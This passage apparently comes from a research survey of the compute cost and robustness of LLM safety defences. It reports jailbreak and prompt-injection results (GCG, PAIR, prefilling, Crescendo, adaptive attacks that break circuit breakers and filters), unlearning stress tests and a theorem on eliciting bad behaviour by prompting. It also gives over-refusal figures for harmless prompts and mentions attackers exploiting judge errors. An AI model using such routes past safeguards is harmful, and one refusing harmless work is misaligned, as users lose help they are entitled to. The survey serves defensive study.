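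FLOPs alone don't determine how long a query takes, partly because a computer can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to generate an answer one token at a time, reading the weights again for each one. Processing 300 prompt tokens takes as many FLOPs as generating 300 answer tokens, but generating the answer takes far longer. Providers also generally charge more for output tokens. Ten copies of a prompt can run in parallel, however, so a user might wait only slightly longer for ten times the computation.

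The delay also depends on where a defence is placed. An output classifier that needs the complete answer delays the first word the user sees, even if the classifier is small. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of external defences, therefore measures extra delay and extra memory separately. A guard model must be held in memory alongside the main model, whereas a trained-in defence merged into the main model's weights needs no extra memory. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces the memory and often the delay, but not the number of operations in the formula.

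### Refusals and repeated questions

If the model in the example gives a 20-token refusal instead of a 300-token answer, the compute needed falls from 9.6 to 5.1 TFLOPs. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on safety examples they generate themselves, found that responses to harmful prompts were consistently shorter than those to harmless ones. If 1% of a public chatbot's queries are harmful, refusals of this length reduce its average compute per query by only about half a percent.

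Unlearning can instead increase the compute a query uses. A model that starts repeating itself on an unlearned subject, as happened with Safe Unlearning without its refusal loss, may continue until it reaches the provider's length limit. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the example query would use 36.8 TFLOPs. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when the circuit breakers have taken effect, then stopping the answer and showing a refusal message.

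Over-refusal adds compute when users rephrase a harmless question and ask again. Zou and colleagues tested 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B. If each additional refused Llama user asks once more and gets an answer, the four extra refusals per hundred queries, at 5.1 TFLOPs each, raise average compute per query by only 2%.

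If those users give up instead, the average inference cost falls, because a refusal takes less compute than an answer. A less helpful model would therefore look more efficient if inference cost were the only measure. A comparison of defences has to report the loss to users separately.

This loss can be large for reasoning models. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) applied six trained-in defences to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The share of harmless test prompts the model refused rose from 6.0% to between 28.0% and 45.5%, depending on the defence. STAR-1, which trains on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, produced the highest rate. On GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9% to 14.8%, but compliance with harmful ones rose from 26.5% to 71.7%. Across the paper's four models, training mostly reduced either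 refusals of harmless prompts or compliance with harmful ones while increasing the other.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured over-refusal on XSTest. The rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and to 41.2% with SafePath, which starts the model's reasoning with a short safety reminder. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline questions than XSTest, so these rates do not apply directly to everyday use.

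External defences can do just as badly. In Goren and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 2% of the PIQA questions without a defence and 51% with Self-Defense, which also uses extra compute for an additional check.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

The largest exception to unchanged inference cost is training a model to reason about safety before it answers. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the best-known version, which OpenAI used to train its o-series reasoning models.

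OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It adds the relevant safety policy to each training prompt, collects responses whose reasoning refers to the policy, and then deletes the policy from the prompts. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model what the policy contains and how to apply it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards responses that are scored highly by another model with access to the policy.

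Because the policy is now in the weights, it takes up no space in the prompt, but the model generates extra tokens to reason about it. In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in cipher for an untraceable way to take payments. The o1 model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to get round its rules, works through the policy and refuses in one line. Nearly all the tokens it generates are reasoning. If such reasoning took 500 tokens in the 8-billion-weight example, the query would need 17.6 TFLOPs instead of 9.6, even though *N* had not changed.

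Measured increases in token use vary widely. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trained AI agents to add a separate block of safety reasoning when a task seemed to need it. For Qwen2.5, safety reasoning rose from 11% to 16% of the tokens per turn on harmless tasks and stayed below 20% on harmful ones. If the rest of the output had stayed the same length, that rise would make the total on harmless tasks about 6% longer. For Phi-4, total token use fell.

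*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways to make a model check its answer against a set of principles: including instructions in every prompt, or training the model to check without them. Training reduced total token use by about 40%, because the prompts were much shorter. The final answers were about twice as long on average, though most of the increase came from one model. Some of the extra length came from better refusals, which included explanations and alternatives.

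Safety training can also shorten a model's reasoning on questions unrelated to safety. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) counted the tokens Qwen3-8B used on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. SafR and SafB are the paper's own methods.

| Safety training | Tokens per question, GPQA-Diamond | Tokens per question, AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
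| None | 7,554 | 14,895 |
| SafB | 6,540 | 14,882 |
| SafR | 5,213 | 14,473 |
| SafeChain | 5,105 | 12,533 |
| SafePath | 4,869 | 11,817 |
| STAR-1 | 3,449 | 12,338 |

By the formula, STAR-1 reduced the computation for a science question from about 121 TFLOPs to 55, not counting the prompt. The saving is nearly seven times the computation for the whole 600-token exchange in the earlier example. But on the larger Qwen3-32B, SafB increased the average number of tokens per science question from 5,151 to 6,452.

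### Controlling the cost of safety reasoning

Several successors to deliberative alignment are designed to limit extra tokens. *SAFER* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning on safe requests, which reduces the delay, though it is still longer than with safety training without explicit reasoning. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) teaches a model to plan a short answer and check it before replying, and includes a variant that stays as efficient as the original model on normal queries. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trains a model with 1.5 billion weights to reason for a requested number of tokens, from 0 to 4,000. At 4,000 tokens, the reasoning alone takes 12 TFLOPs, more than the larger model's entire answer in the example.

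A fixed limit on safety reasoning may not suit every prompt. *RAPO* (2026) found that sentences about safety made up a larger share of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning when the model refused an attack than when the attack succeeded. It concludes that more complicated attacks need more safety reasoning. If so, the compute needed per query depends partly on the attacker, who can increase it by disguising the query more thoroughly.

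Results from Ri and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may do little to change whether a model refuses. They cut off the reasoning of four open-weight models after its first fifth and sampled eight answers from that point. The decision to refuse or answer was nearly always the same across the samples. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from the activations at the first token of the reasoning. Even when a model's reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring an answer, the decision was already settled in about three-quarters of cases.

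This suggests a model could often decide whether to refuse with much less reasoning, though the remaining tokens may still improve the answer itself. The result comes from moderately sized models. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but the two models differ in much more than safety training.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains a model to judge a request's safety before starting its main reasoning, which could in principle be skipped when the model refuses. In the paper's tests, the method balanced answering harmful requests against refusing harmless ones better than the alternatives did, but it still made the second error noticeably often in some settings.

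Developers can also save computation by having a large model produce the safety reasoning once, during training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) fine-tunes weaker models on examples from stronger reasoning models. The stronger models run only while the developer prepares the data, so each later query uses only the fine-tuned model's computation, including any reasoning it has learned to write.

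A defence that reasons explicitly can sometimes use fewer tokens than one that does not. *ReasAlign* (2026), a reasoning defence against prompt injection, used more tokens than Meta SecAlign, a trained-in defence without explicit reasoning, in most tests, but fewer on AlpacaEval2, a test of general instructions. The comparison counted only tasks the models completed, because failed tasks often end in very short replies. Sampling several lines of reasoning and choosing among them multiplies token use roughly by the number of samples.

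### Lost ability

A defence can leave inference cost unchanged and still make the model worse. Zou and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with circuit breakers to R2D2, a Mistral model that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacks generated along the way). Both have the same number of weights as the original model, so they cost about the same per token. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the original scored 7.60, the circuit-breaker model 7.53 and R2D2 6.00. R2D2 did not start from the same chat model, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

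An average score can hide losses on individual benchmarks. Circuit breakers left Mistral's average over six standard benchmarks unchanged at 65.4%, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, fell from 84.8% to 82.6%. A gain in mathematics helped offset that loss.

*Safety Tax* is named after the loss of reasoning ability in models after safety training. Shorter reasoning could be one form of this loss, so a fall in token use counts as a saving only if the answers remain as good. A developer who switches to a larger model to make up for the lost ability uses more computation. Since computation is proportional to the number of weights, *N*, replacing a model of 8 billion weights with one of 12 billion adds 50% to the computation for every query.

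## Experiments with adversarial prompts

Two defences can require the same compute to run but differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B several kinds of safety training, none of which changed the number of weights. When they disguised harmful questions with manually written jailbreaks, one version of the model gave harmful answers 54.3% of the time and another 0.8%.

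### Training on 100 questions, testing on 100 others

The researchers took 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They trained each version of the model on 100 of them and tested it on the other 100. The training data contained no jailbreaks.

Three of the attacks require only prompt access: asking the question directly, using one of ten manually written jailbreaks, and PAIR, in which a second language model revises the prompt after each reply. AutoDAN also requires the model's token probabilities, and GCG requires its weights. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Anyone with the weights can do this, and some providers have allowed it.

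The table shows attack success rates on the unseen questions, in per cent. The last column is the share of 250 harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

| Training | Plain | Manual | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 25 | 67.8 | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 4.0 |
| Refusal training | 17 | 54.3 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 4.4 |
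| DPO, large *β* | 0 | 24.1 | 42 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 8.8 |
| DPO, small *β* | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 35.6 |
| RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 11.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 3.9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 29.6 |

The difference between refusal training and unlearning was clearest under prefilling attacks, which skip the point at which the model would refuse. Refusal training did not reduce the attack's success rate, as one would expect if that training mainly changes the opening of an answer. RMU, circuit breakers and Safe Unlearning each cut the success rate from 87% to zero.

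PAIR was harder to stop. After Safe Unlearning, it still succeeded on 15 of the 100 questions with Llama and 26 with Mistral-7B, down from 80 and 73. Many of its successes involved the open-ended requests described earlier.

Small differences in the table mean little, because a defence that failed 3% of the time would still show no failures on 100 questions about one time in twenty. The manual figure of 0.8% is an average over ten jailbreaks. If the researchers tried all ten on every question, it means eight harmful answers out of 1,000, and an attacker who tried all ten could have got harmful answers to as many as eight of the 100 questions.

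The choice of baseline may exaggerate the improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that the "undefended" model was trained further on harmless conversations, which may have weakened its original refusals.

Safe Unlearning raised over-refusal from 4.0% to 29.6%. Circuit breakers gave similar protection with an over-refusal rate of only 5.2%, so a model can resist these attacks without refusing so many harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues expect that adding harmless questions to the training data would lower Safe Unlearning's rate.

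### Why unlearning carried over to new questions

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to similarities among harmful answers, which have similar activations, as described earlier, and also share steps. For example, a fake ID appears both in a training answer about buying a handgun and in an unseen answer about getting a bomb through airport security.

Harmful answers also share stock phrases. In one harmful answer, Safe Unlearning cut the probability of a token in "Here are some steps to consider" from 35% to about two in 100 billion. In a reply to a harmless question about business etiquette in Japan, a similar opening still had a probability of 93%. The suppression therefore depends on context, which helps explain how the model stayed useful. However, the over-refusal rate suggests that the suppression often extends to harmless contexts.

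The researchers split a single list at random, so the test questions were new but covered the same kinds of harm as the training questions. In a harder test, Zou and colleagues sorted their training data for circuit breakers into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Protection was strongest within the category used for training, and protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to it. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime.

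Zhang and colleagues found similar limits when they ran GCG against the Safe Unlearning model on 240 questions from AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 16 categories of risk. Some failures involved implicit harm, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality in a biased way, where there is no specific knowledge to remove. Others involved information that is harmful only in some contexts, such as instructions for building a chemical sprayer.

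### Circuit breakers in the original tests

Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests. One test uses plain requests, and six use attacks that alter the prompt. The other three give the attacker more control: prefilling the model's response, changing the prompt's embeddings (the numbers that represent it inside the model), and changing the model's later activations.

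The average fell from 18.7% to 2.6% for the six prompt attacks and from 85.5% to 7.2% for the three stronger attacks. The second drop accounts for more than two-thirds of the improvement in the headline figure. PAIR was the most successful prompt attack on the defended model, at 7.5%.

These results differ from Zhang and colleagues' mainly in how often the attack succeeded before each team added its defence. PAIR succeeded 18.7% of the time against Zou and colleagues' model without circuit breakers, compared with 80% against Zhang and colleagues' undefended model. The two teams used different versions of Llama and different baselines, so comparing the size of their improvements would be misleading.

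Zou and colleagues also tested the activation probe described earlier. Across five of the tests, the average attack success rate on Llama was 32.6% with refusal training alone, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The probe and the circuit breakers refused the same share of harmless requests. The probe, an external defence that adds almost no computation, therefore came close to matching circuit breakers, which are trained into the model. However, the attackers did not know about the probe and did not try to evade it.

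The circuit-breaker tests covered only single messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), citing two earlier studies, describes an attack called Crescendo as highly effective against circuit breakers. Crescendo spreads a request over several turns and requires only the ability to send prompts.

### Attacks designed for the defence

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) was the first re-test of circuit breakers and came within months. It made three simple changes to the embedding attack that Zou and colleagues had used. Without any tuning, the modified attack raised the success rate from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama.

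The paper calls the attack unrealistically strong as a test of closed models, because only someone with the weights can change a model's embeddings. The attack is realistic for open-weight models. Using it also showed that the low original figures depended on a weak version of the attack.

An attack's settings can change which defence looks better. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) ran an embedding attack in six configurations. One succeeded 2% of the time against circuit breakers and 20% against RepBend, another defence that works on activations. A different configuration reversed the order, with 12% against circuit breakers and 2% against RepBend.

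In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reported a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench using text prompts. The attacker was a language model without safety training, which improved through reinforcement learning on the results of the prompts it tried. The researchers also gave it the methodology section of the circuit-breaker paper.

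The attacker's feedback included the defended model's token probabilities, which gave it somewhat more access than an ordinary chat user has. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because a model rewarded by an automated judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting past the defence.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences in the study, although most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported rates near zero. The study tested only two of them, circuit breakers and RPO, against jailbreaks. RPO, a protective text that the developer adds to the prompt, failed 98% of the time. The study tested the other ten against prompt injection, so the 90% figure is only partly about jailbreaks.

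Defences that use extra computation did not reliably do better. Four of the 12 defences were filters that run a separate classifier on each query. The attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks, though the researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Why fixed tests mislead

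Suppose there are 1,000 ways to disguise a request, and a public benchmark of fixed attacks contains 100 of them. A developer trains a model that resists all 100 but only half of the other 900. The attack success rate on the benchmark is zero, but an attacker who picks at random from the other 900 needs two attempts on average to succeed.

A defence can overfit to a benchmark even if its developer doesn't train on it. Zou and colleagues did not train on particular attacks, but they chose their training settings using fixed attack examples from HarmBench's validation set. Such choices can make a defence stronger against known attacks than unknown ones. In most machine learning, a model that does well only on familiar cases is still partly useful, but attackers look for unfamiliar ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* observes that new attacks often have the least trouble with the very defences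 that stop almost everything in a public benchmark.

Adaptive testing has since become more common. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls it necessary for credible safety claims and notes that attackers have also broken other activation-based defences by searching for prompts that produce harmful answers but harmless-looking activations. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every attack result comes from an adversary that knows the defence it faces, and the paper identifies the one defence it did not have the budget to test adaptively. It presents its results as the outcome of a harder test, not as corrections to the original papers.

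A defence that withstands one adaptive attacker may still fail against another. *The Attacker Moves Second* also reports a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both the participants and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each.

### How much effort the attacks took

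*The Attacker Moves Second* tests whether an attacker with plenty of computing power can break each defence. It deliberately does not measure how hard this is. That is normal in computer security, where a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing does not count as secure. But a developer choosing between two breakable defences would want to know which is harder to break.

The number of attempts may explain much of the gap between the 3.8% and 100% attack success rates for circuit breakers. For each harmful request, the attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts, or 160 in total. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 99.8%. Real attempts are not independent, and some of the attacks in the original average already involved many tries, but a low average success rate still offers little protection against a persistent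 attacker.

The study reports the number of queries for its prompt-injection tests, which allowed up to 800 per scenario. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Meta SecAlign is a version of that model with a defence trained into its weights, while the other defences leave the weights unchanged. The median number of queries covers only the scenarios in which the adaptive attack succeeded.

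| Defence | Fixed attack, success | Adaptive attack, success | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 39% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 | 54% |
| Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 22 | 29% |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 22 | 58% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 22 | 51% |
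| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 31% |
| MELON | 23% | 95% | 13 | 58% |

Training the defence into the weights hardly changed how often the adaptive attack eventually succeeded, but it raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37. A provider that monitors accounts might catch some attackers during the extra queries. PIGuard stopped more attacks and slowed the rest further, but the system completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it.

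The choice of model mattered as much as the defence. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini without added defences, with a median of 58 queries. The study gives no comparable query counts for circuit breakers, so it does not show whether they delay a jailbreak by a similar amount.

### JPU and other newer defences

Wang and colleagues designed JPU to search for new jailbreaks during training so that it can keep up with changing attacks. One of their tests, MIX-JAIL, combines 70,000 prompts derived from six jailbreak methods. CKU is an earlier unlearning defence that protects the weights most important for useful knowledge.

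| Defence | MIX-JAIL success, Llama-2-7B | MIX-JAIL success, Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.15% | 16.43% |
| Eraser | 14.76% | 15.90% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45% | 15.65% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.15% | 14.80% |
| CKU | 8.15% | 14.10% |
| JPU | 4.44% | 12.20% |

JPU performed best on both models, cutting the attack success rate by 79% on Llama-2 but only 26% on Llama-3. The other defences did poorly on Llama-3. Safe Unlearning, which had almost eliminated manual jailbreaks in Zhang and colleagues' tests, reduced the rate there by less than one percentage point.

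The test also gave JPU some advantages. JPU's training included some of the 50 harmful AdvB-Short requests that MIX-JAIL uses, though with different jailbreak templates. The prompts are varied, but Wang and colleagues assembled them in advance, so the test does not show what an attacker could achieve by targeting JPU specifically.

The 12.20% figure may also understate the risk, because the share of requests for which at least one disguise worked could be much higher. If MIX-JAIL spreads its prompts evenly, each request appears in 1,400 disguises, and the defended Llama-3 gave harmful answers to about 170 of them on average.

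JPU also kept success rates for standard jailbreaks such as GCG below 1% on both models, though AutoDAN still reached 11% on one set of requests. On XSTest, JPU halved Llama-3's refusals of harmless questions from 3.2% to 1.6%, so its resistance did not come from refusing more of everything. Safe Unlearning raised these refusals to 5.4%. A version of JPU trained on a fixed collection of jailbreaks, even a diverse one, resisted attacks less well than the full method, which supports continuing to search for new jailbreaks.

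*SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for unlearning. It describes a method that traces harmful tokens to particular weights and suppresses them, and it calls the resulting forgetting irreversible. Blocking a set of known jailbreaks does not establish this, because a different prompt might still recover the answer. The unlearning method in *DUET* (2026) had the lowest attack success rate of those compared on 100 questions rephrased as academic or fictional requests, but the paper still describes the model as vulnerable to jailbreaks.

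### Independent tests of unlearning

A defence's developers have less reason than outsiders to look hard for its failures. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested four unlearning methods from other research groups and a fifth, OrthoGrad, which Fetaya had helped to develop. They asked the WMDP biology questions directly and then under three attacks. One attack used the model's weights to find text that would bring back correct answers when added to the prompt. The other two, including Crescendo, did not use the weights.

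They also had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless biology questions close to the hazardous material, to check what other knowledge the model had lost. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B, where guessing would score 25%. The column for attacks without access to the weights shows the better of the two attacks. ELM trains a model to avoid words that suggest expertise in the subject, SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and OrthoGrad adjusts each update so that it interferes less with the retain set.

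| Method | Asked directly | Attack using weights | Attack without weights | General knowledge (MMLU) | Nearby harmless biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.1 | – | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 25.7 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 25.3 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 24.7 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 24.7 | 53.8 | 38 |

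For four of the five methods, the attack using the weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. SimNPO and RMU looked almost equally effective when the model was asked directly, but under attack, accuracy was 60.1% with SimNPO and 28.1% with RMU. The attacks without the weights recovered no accuracy on this model. That is encouraging for a developer who keeps the weights private, although anyone could type in a prompt that was found using them.

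RMU resisted the attacks, but the model lost a third of its general score and did no better than guessing on the nearby harmless questions. In cybersecurity, RMU resisted every attack, but the model's general score was 23.0%, so it had lost nearly all its other abilities too. The Zephyr-7B version released by RMU's developers kept its general score within about one percentage point of the original model's. It still lost half its accuracy on the nearby biology questions, and the best attack raised its hazardous score from 31.7% to 36.4%.

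Diamant and colleagues did not have a biologist check the harmless biology questions, because they found that this would take too much specialist time. The undefended Llama answered all 100 correctly, so the questions may have been easy. If so, the losses after unlearning would be more worrying, because the treated models failed easy questions that the original model had answered correctly.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that attacks that search for the best text to add to a prompt might put information about the answers into the prompt instead of recovering it from the model. A high score would then not prove that the knowledge had survived. A string of 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can carry roughly 1,500 bits of information, while the right answer to a four-option question requires only two bits. Diamant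 and colleagues used an attack of this type.

The objection is weaker when a simple change to the prompt works. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), unrelated filler text in another language raised the accuracy of a model treated with ELM to 57.3%. Such filler cannot supply answers, so the knowledge must have come from the model. The same changes did not significantly affect RMU or circuit breakers. Diamant and colleagues also found ELM vulnerable to attacks that do not use the weights. Crescendo raised the biology score of Zephyr-7B treated with ELM from 26.6% to 54.1%.

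In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates for attackers who can only send prompts. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about TOFU's 200 invented authors, used four methods to make it forget two of them, and had another model write and revise prompts to recover the facts. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO (a variant that also teaches alternative answers) and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against the model without unlearning. SimNPO had scored 0.999 out of 1 on the usual test of forgetting.

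These figures probably overstate how much the models remembered. An automated judge counted an attack as successful if its leakage score exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three cases, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. The paper's main example is a model correctly stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that wasn't trained on information about the author might guess from the name.

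Both 2026 studies found that a good score on direct questions is weak evidence of resistance to attack, but they found different methods most resistant. RMU resisted attacks best in Diamant and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B and worst in Gupta and colleagues' tests. The studies differed in their models, the material to be forgotten and their measures of success, so neither ranking is a safe guide to how RMU would perform on another model.

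## Experiments that measure computation on both sides

A model with a trained-in defence uses about as much computation on a jailbreak as on a harmless request of the same length, while an attacker can use as much as they like to find the jailbreak. This seems to imply that trained-in defences are weak because they use little computation, and that a defence that used more per query would resist attacks for longer.

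A defender can sometimes make an attack much harder with almost no extra computation. A bank's computer takes about as long to check an eight-digit PIN as a four-digit one, but a thief may need 100 million guesses to find the longer PIN instead of 10,000. Training could do the same for a language model if it made jailbreaks harder to find. But a model has no exact rule for which inputs to accept, so researchers have to measure how much work an attack takes.

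### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Training can make a behaviour rare without making it impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions some prompt will then bring the behaviour back, however rare it has become. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = *α*P₋ + (1 − *α*)P₊

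P is the probability the model assigns to a text. P₋ is the text's probability under a source that behaves badly, P₊ is its probability under one that behaves well, and *α* is the weight of the bad source before any prompt.

A prompt changes these weights, because each sentence is evidence about which source the text comes from. Suppose *α* is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 1,000 times as likely under the bad source as under the good one. The two sources have about equal weight after two sentences. After a third, the bad source has 99.9% of the weight, and the model continues much as that source would.

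In general, each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by about e^*β*, where *β* measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. In the example, *β* is 6.9. The theorem guarantees that a prompt with this many sentences is enough:

length = (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4) / *β*

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (worst) to +1 (best). The prompt brings the model's average score to within *ε* of a negative ceiling that the bad source never exceeds. With *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 sentences for the example, so three are enough. The proof relies on four assumptions:

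- The bad source has some weight, so *α* is greater than zero.
- The bad source behaves badly after any prompt.
- Each new sentence from the bad source adds at least *β* of evidence on average, however long the prompt already is.
- Every sentence has a true behaviour score.

The result also covers only the next sentence the model writes, not a long set of instructions.

Truly forgetting the behaviour would break the first assumption, but making it rarer makes little difference. In the example, cutting *α* by another factor of a million adds only two sentences to the prompt. Halving *β* would double the prompt length, but safety training may raise *β* instead. Wolf and colleagues estimated that *β* was five times higher in a safety-trained Llama 2 model than in the version without that training. They conjecture that the training made bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit with a prompt.

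The theorem doesn't show that attackers can find the prompt with little computation. The proof builds the prompt from the bad source's text, and nobody can separate that source from a real model. Wolf and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-chat to behave badly and used that copy's text. About three sentences were enough to change the original model's behaviour, but the tests concerned agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, not dangerous knowledge.

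The paper also covers a defence in which the provider runs the model *n* times and shows only the best-behaved answer. This increases the length at which a jailbreak prompt is guaranteed to work by (log *n*)/*β* sentences. In the example, 1,000 runs use 1,000 times as much inference computation and add one sentence. The theorem therefore gives no reason to attribute the weakness to a fixed amount of inference computation. But its lengths are upper bounds, so it can't show how much repeated sampling helps in practice.

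### Four versions of one model

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation attackers needed against four versions of Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The base version had only pre-training. The second added supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, the third added direct preference optimization (DPO), and the fourth added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. All four versions need the same computation per token.

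The researchers gave three attacks (a template attack, PAIR and GCG) up to ten attempts at each of 200 HarmBench requests. The template attack picked at random from eight ready-made ways to present a request, and GCG optimised a string of extra tokens. The researchers added up the FLOPs until an attack succeeded or ran out of attempts, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows the average TFLOPs per request at the point where the attack had succeeded on half the requests.

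| Version | Template attack | PAIR | GCG | Template success within ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 | 100% |
| SFT | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached | 50% |
| DPO | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 | 67% |
| RLVR | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 | 90% |

Training alone changed the computation needed for a template attack by a factor of 5.7. Supervised fine-tuning gave the most protection, and the later stages removed some of it. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data for DPO covered too few attacks and that RLVR's rewards made careful refusals less common, but did not test either explanation.

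The reported amounts of computation are hard to reconcile with the paper's method. Its automated judge has 8 billion weights and processes about 2,000 tokens per answer. That would take 32 TFLOPs, more than three times the total reported for the base model. The ranking of the four versions is more reliable, because the success rates in the last column put them in the same order.

The judge also makes mistakes. In the paper's example of a successful PAIR attack, the original request was about downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, the prompt was about sharing open-source software, but the judge still classified the answer as unsafe.

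The test allowed only ten attempts, and the SFT version only just reached 50% within them, so 52.4 TFLOPs is close to the most the test could have measured. In one recorded attack on that version, a template that had failed on the second attempt worked on the tenth, so repetition alone can also succeed. The study included no attacks designed for a particular defence and no unlearned models, so its fivefold range applies to ordinary fine-tuning and may not hold for unlearning.

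### Larger models and safety training

Testing models of different sizes is another way to check whether more computation per query makes a model more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The larger model needs about 15 times as much computation per token, but the template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts, compared with 99% for the smaller model.

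Size helped more against GCG, whose success rate fell from 99% to 73%. The computation needed to reach 50% rose twentyfold, mostly because larger models take more computation to run and each GCG step runs the target on 128 candidate prompts. Attackers can avoid this extra computation by optimising the prompt on a small model and trying it on a large one. Prompts optimised on the 0.5-billion-weight model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B.

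Safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another without changing its size. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the original to 75% on the safety-trained model, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces odd strings of tokens. Template attacks on the safety-trained model needed about five times as much computation for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests.

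### Training against attacking

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared the attacker's computation with the computation a defender uses for adversarial training, which adds no computation at inference. Most of their models were classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, for tasks such as separating spam from ordinary email.

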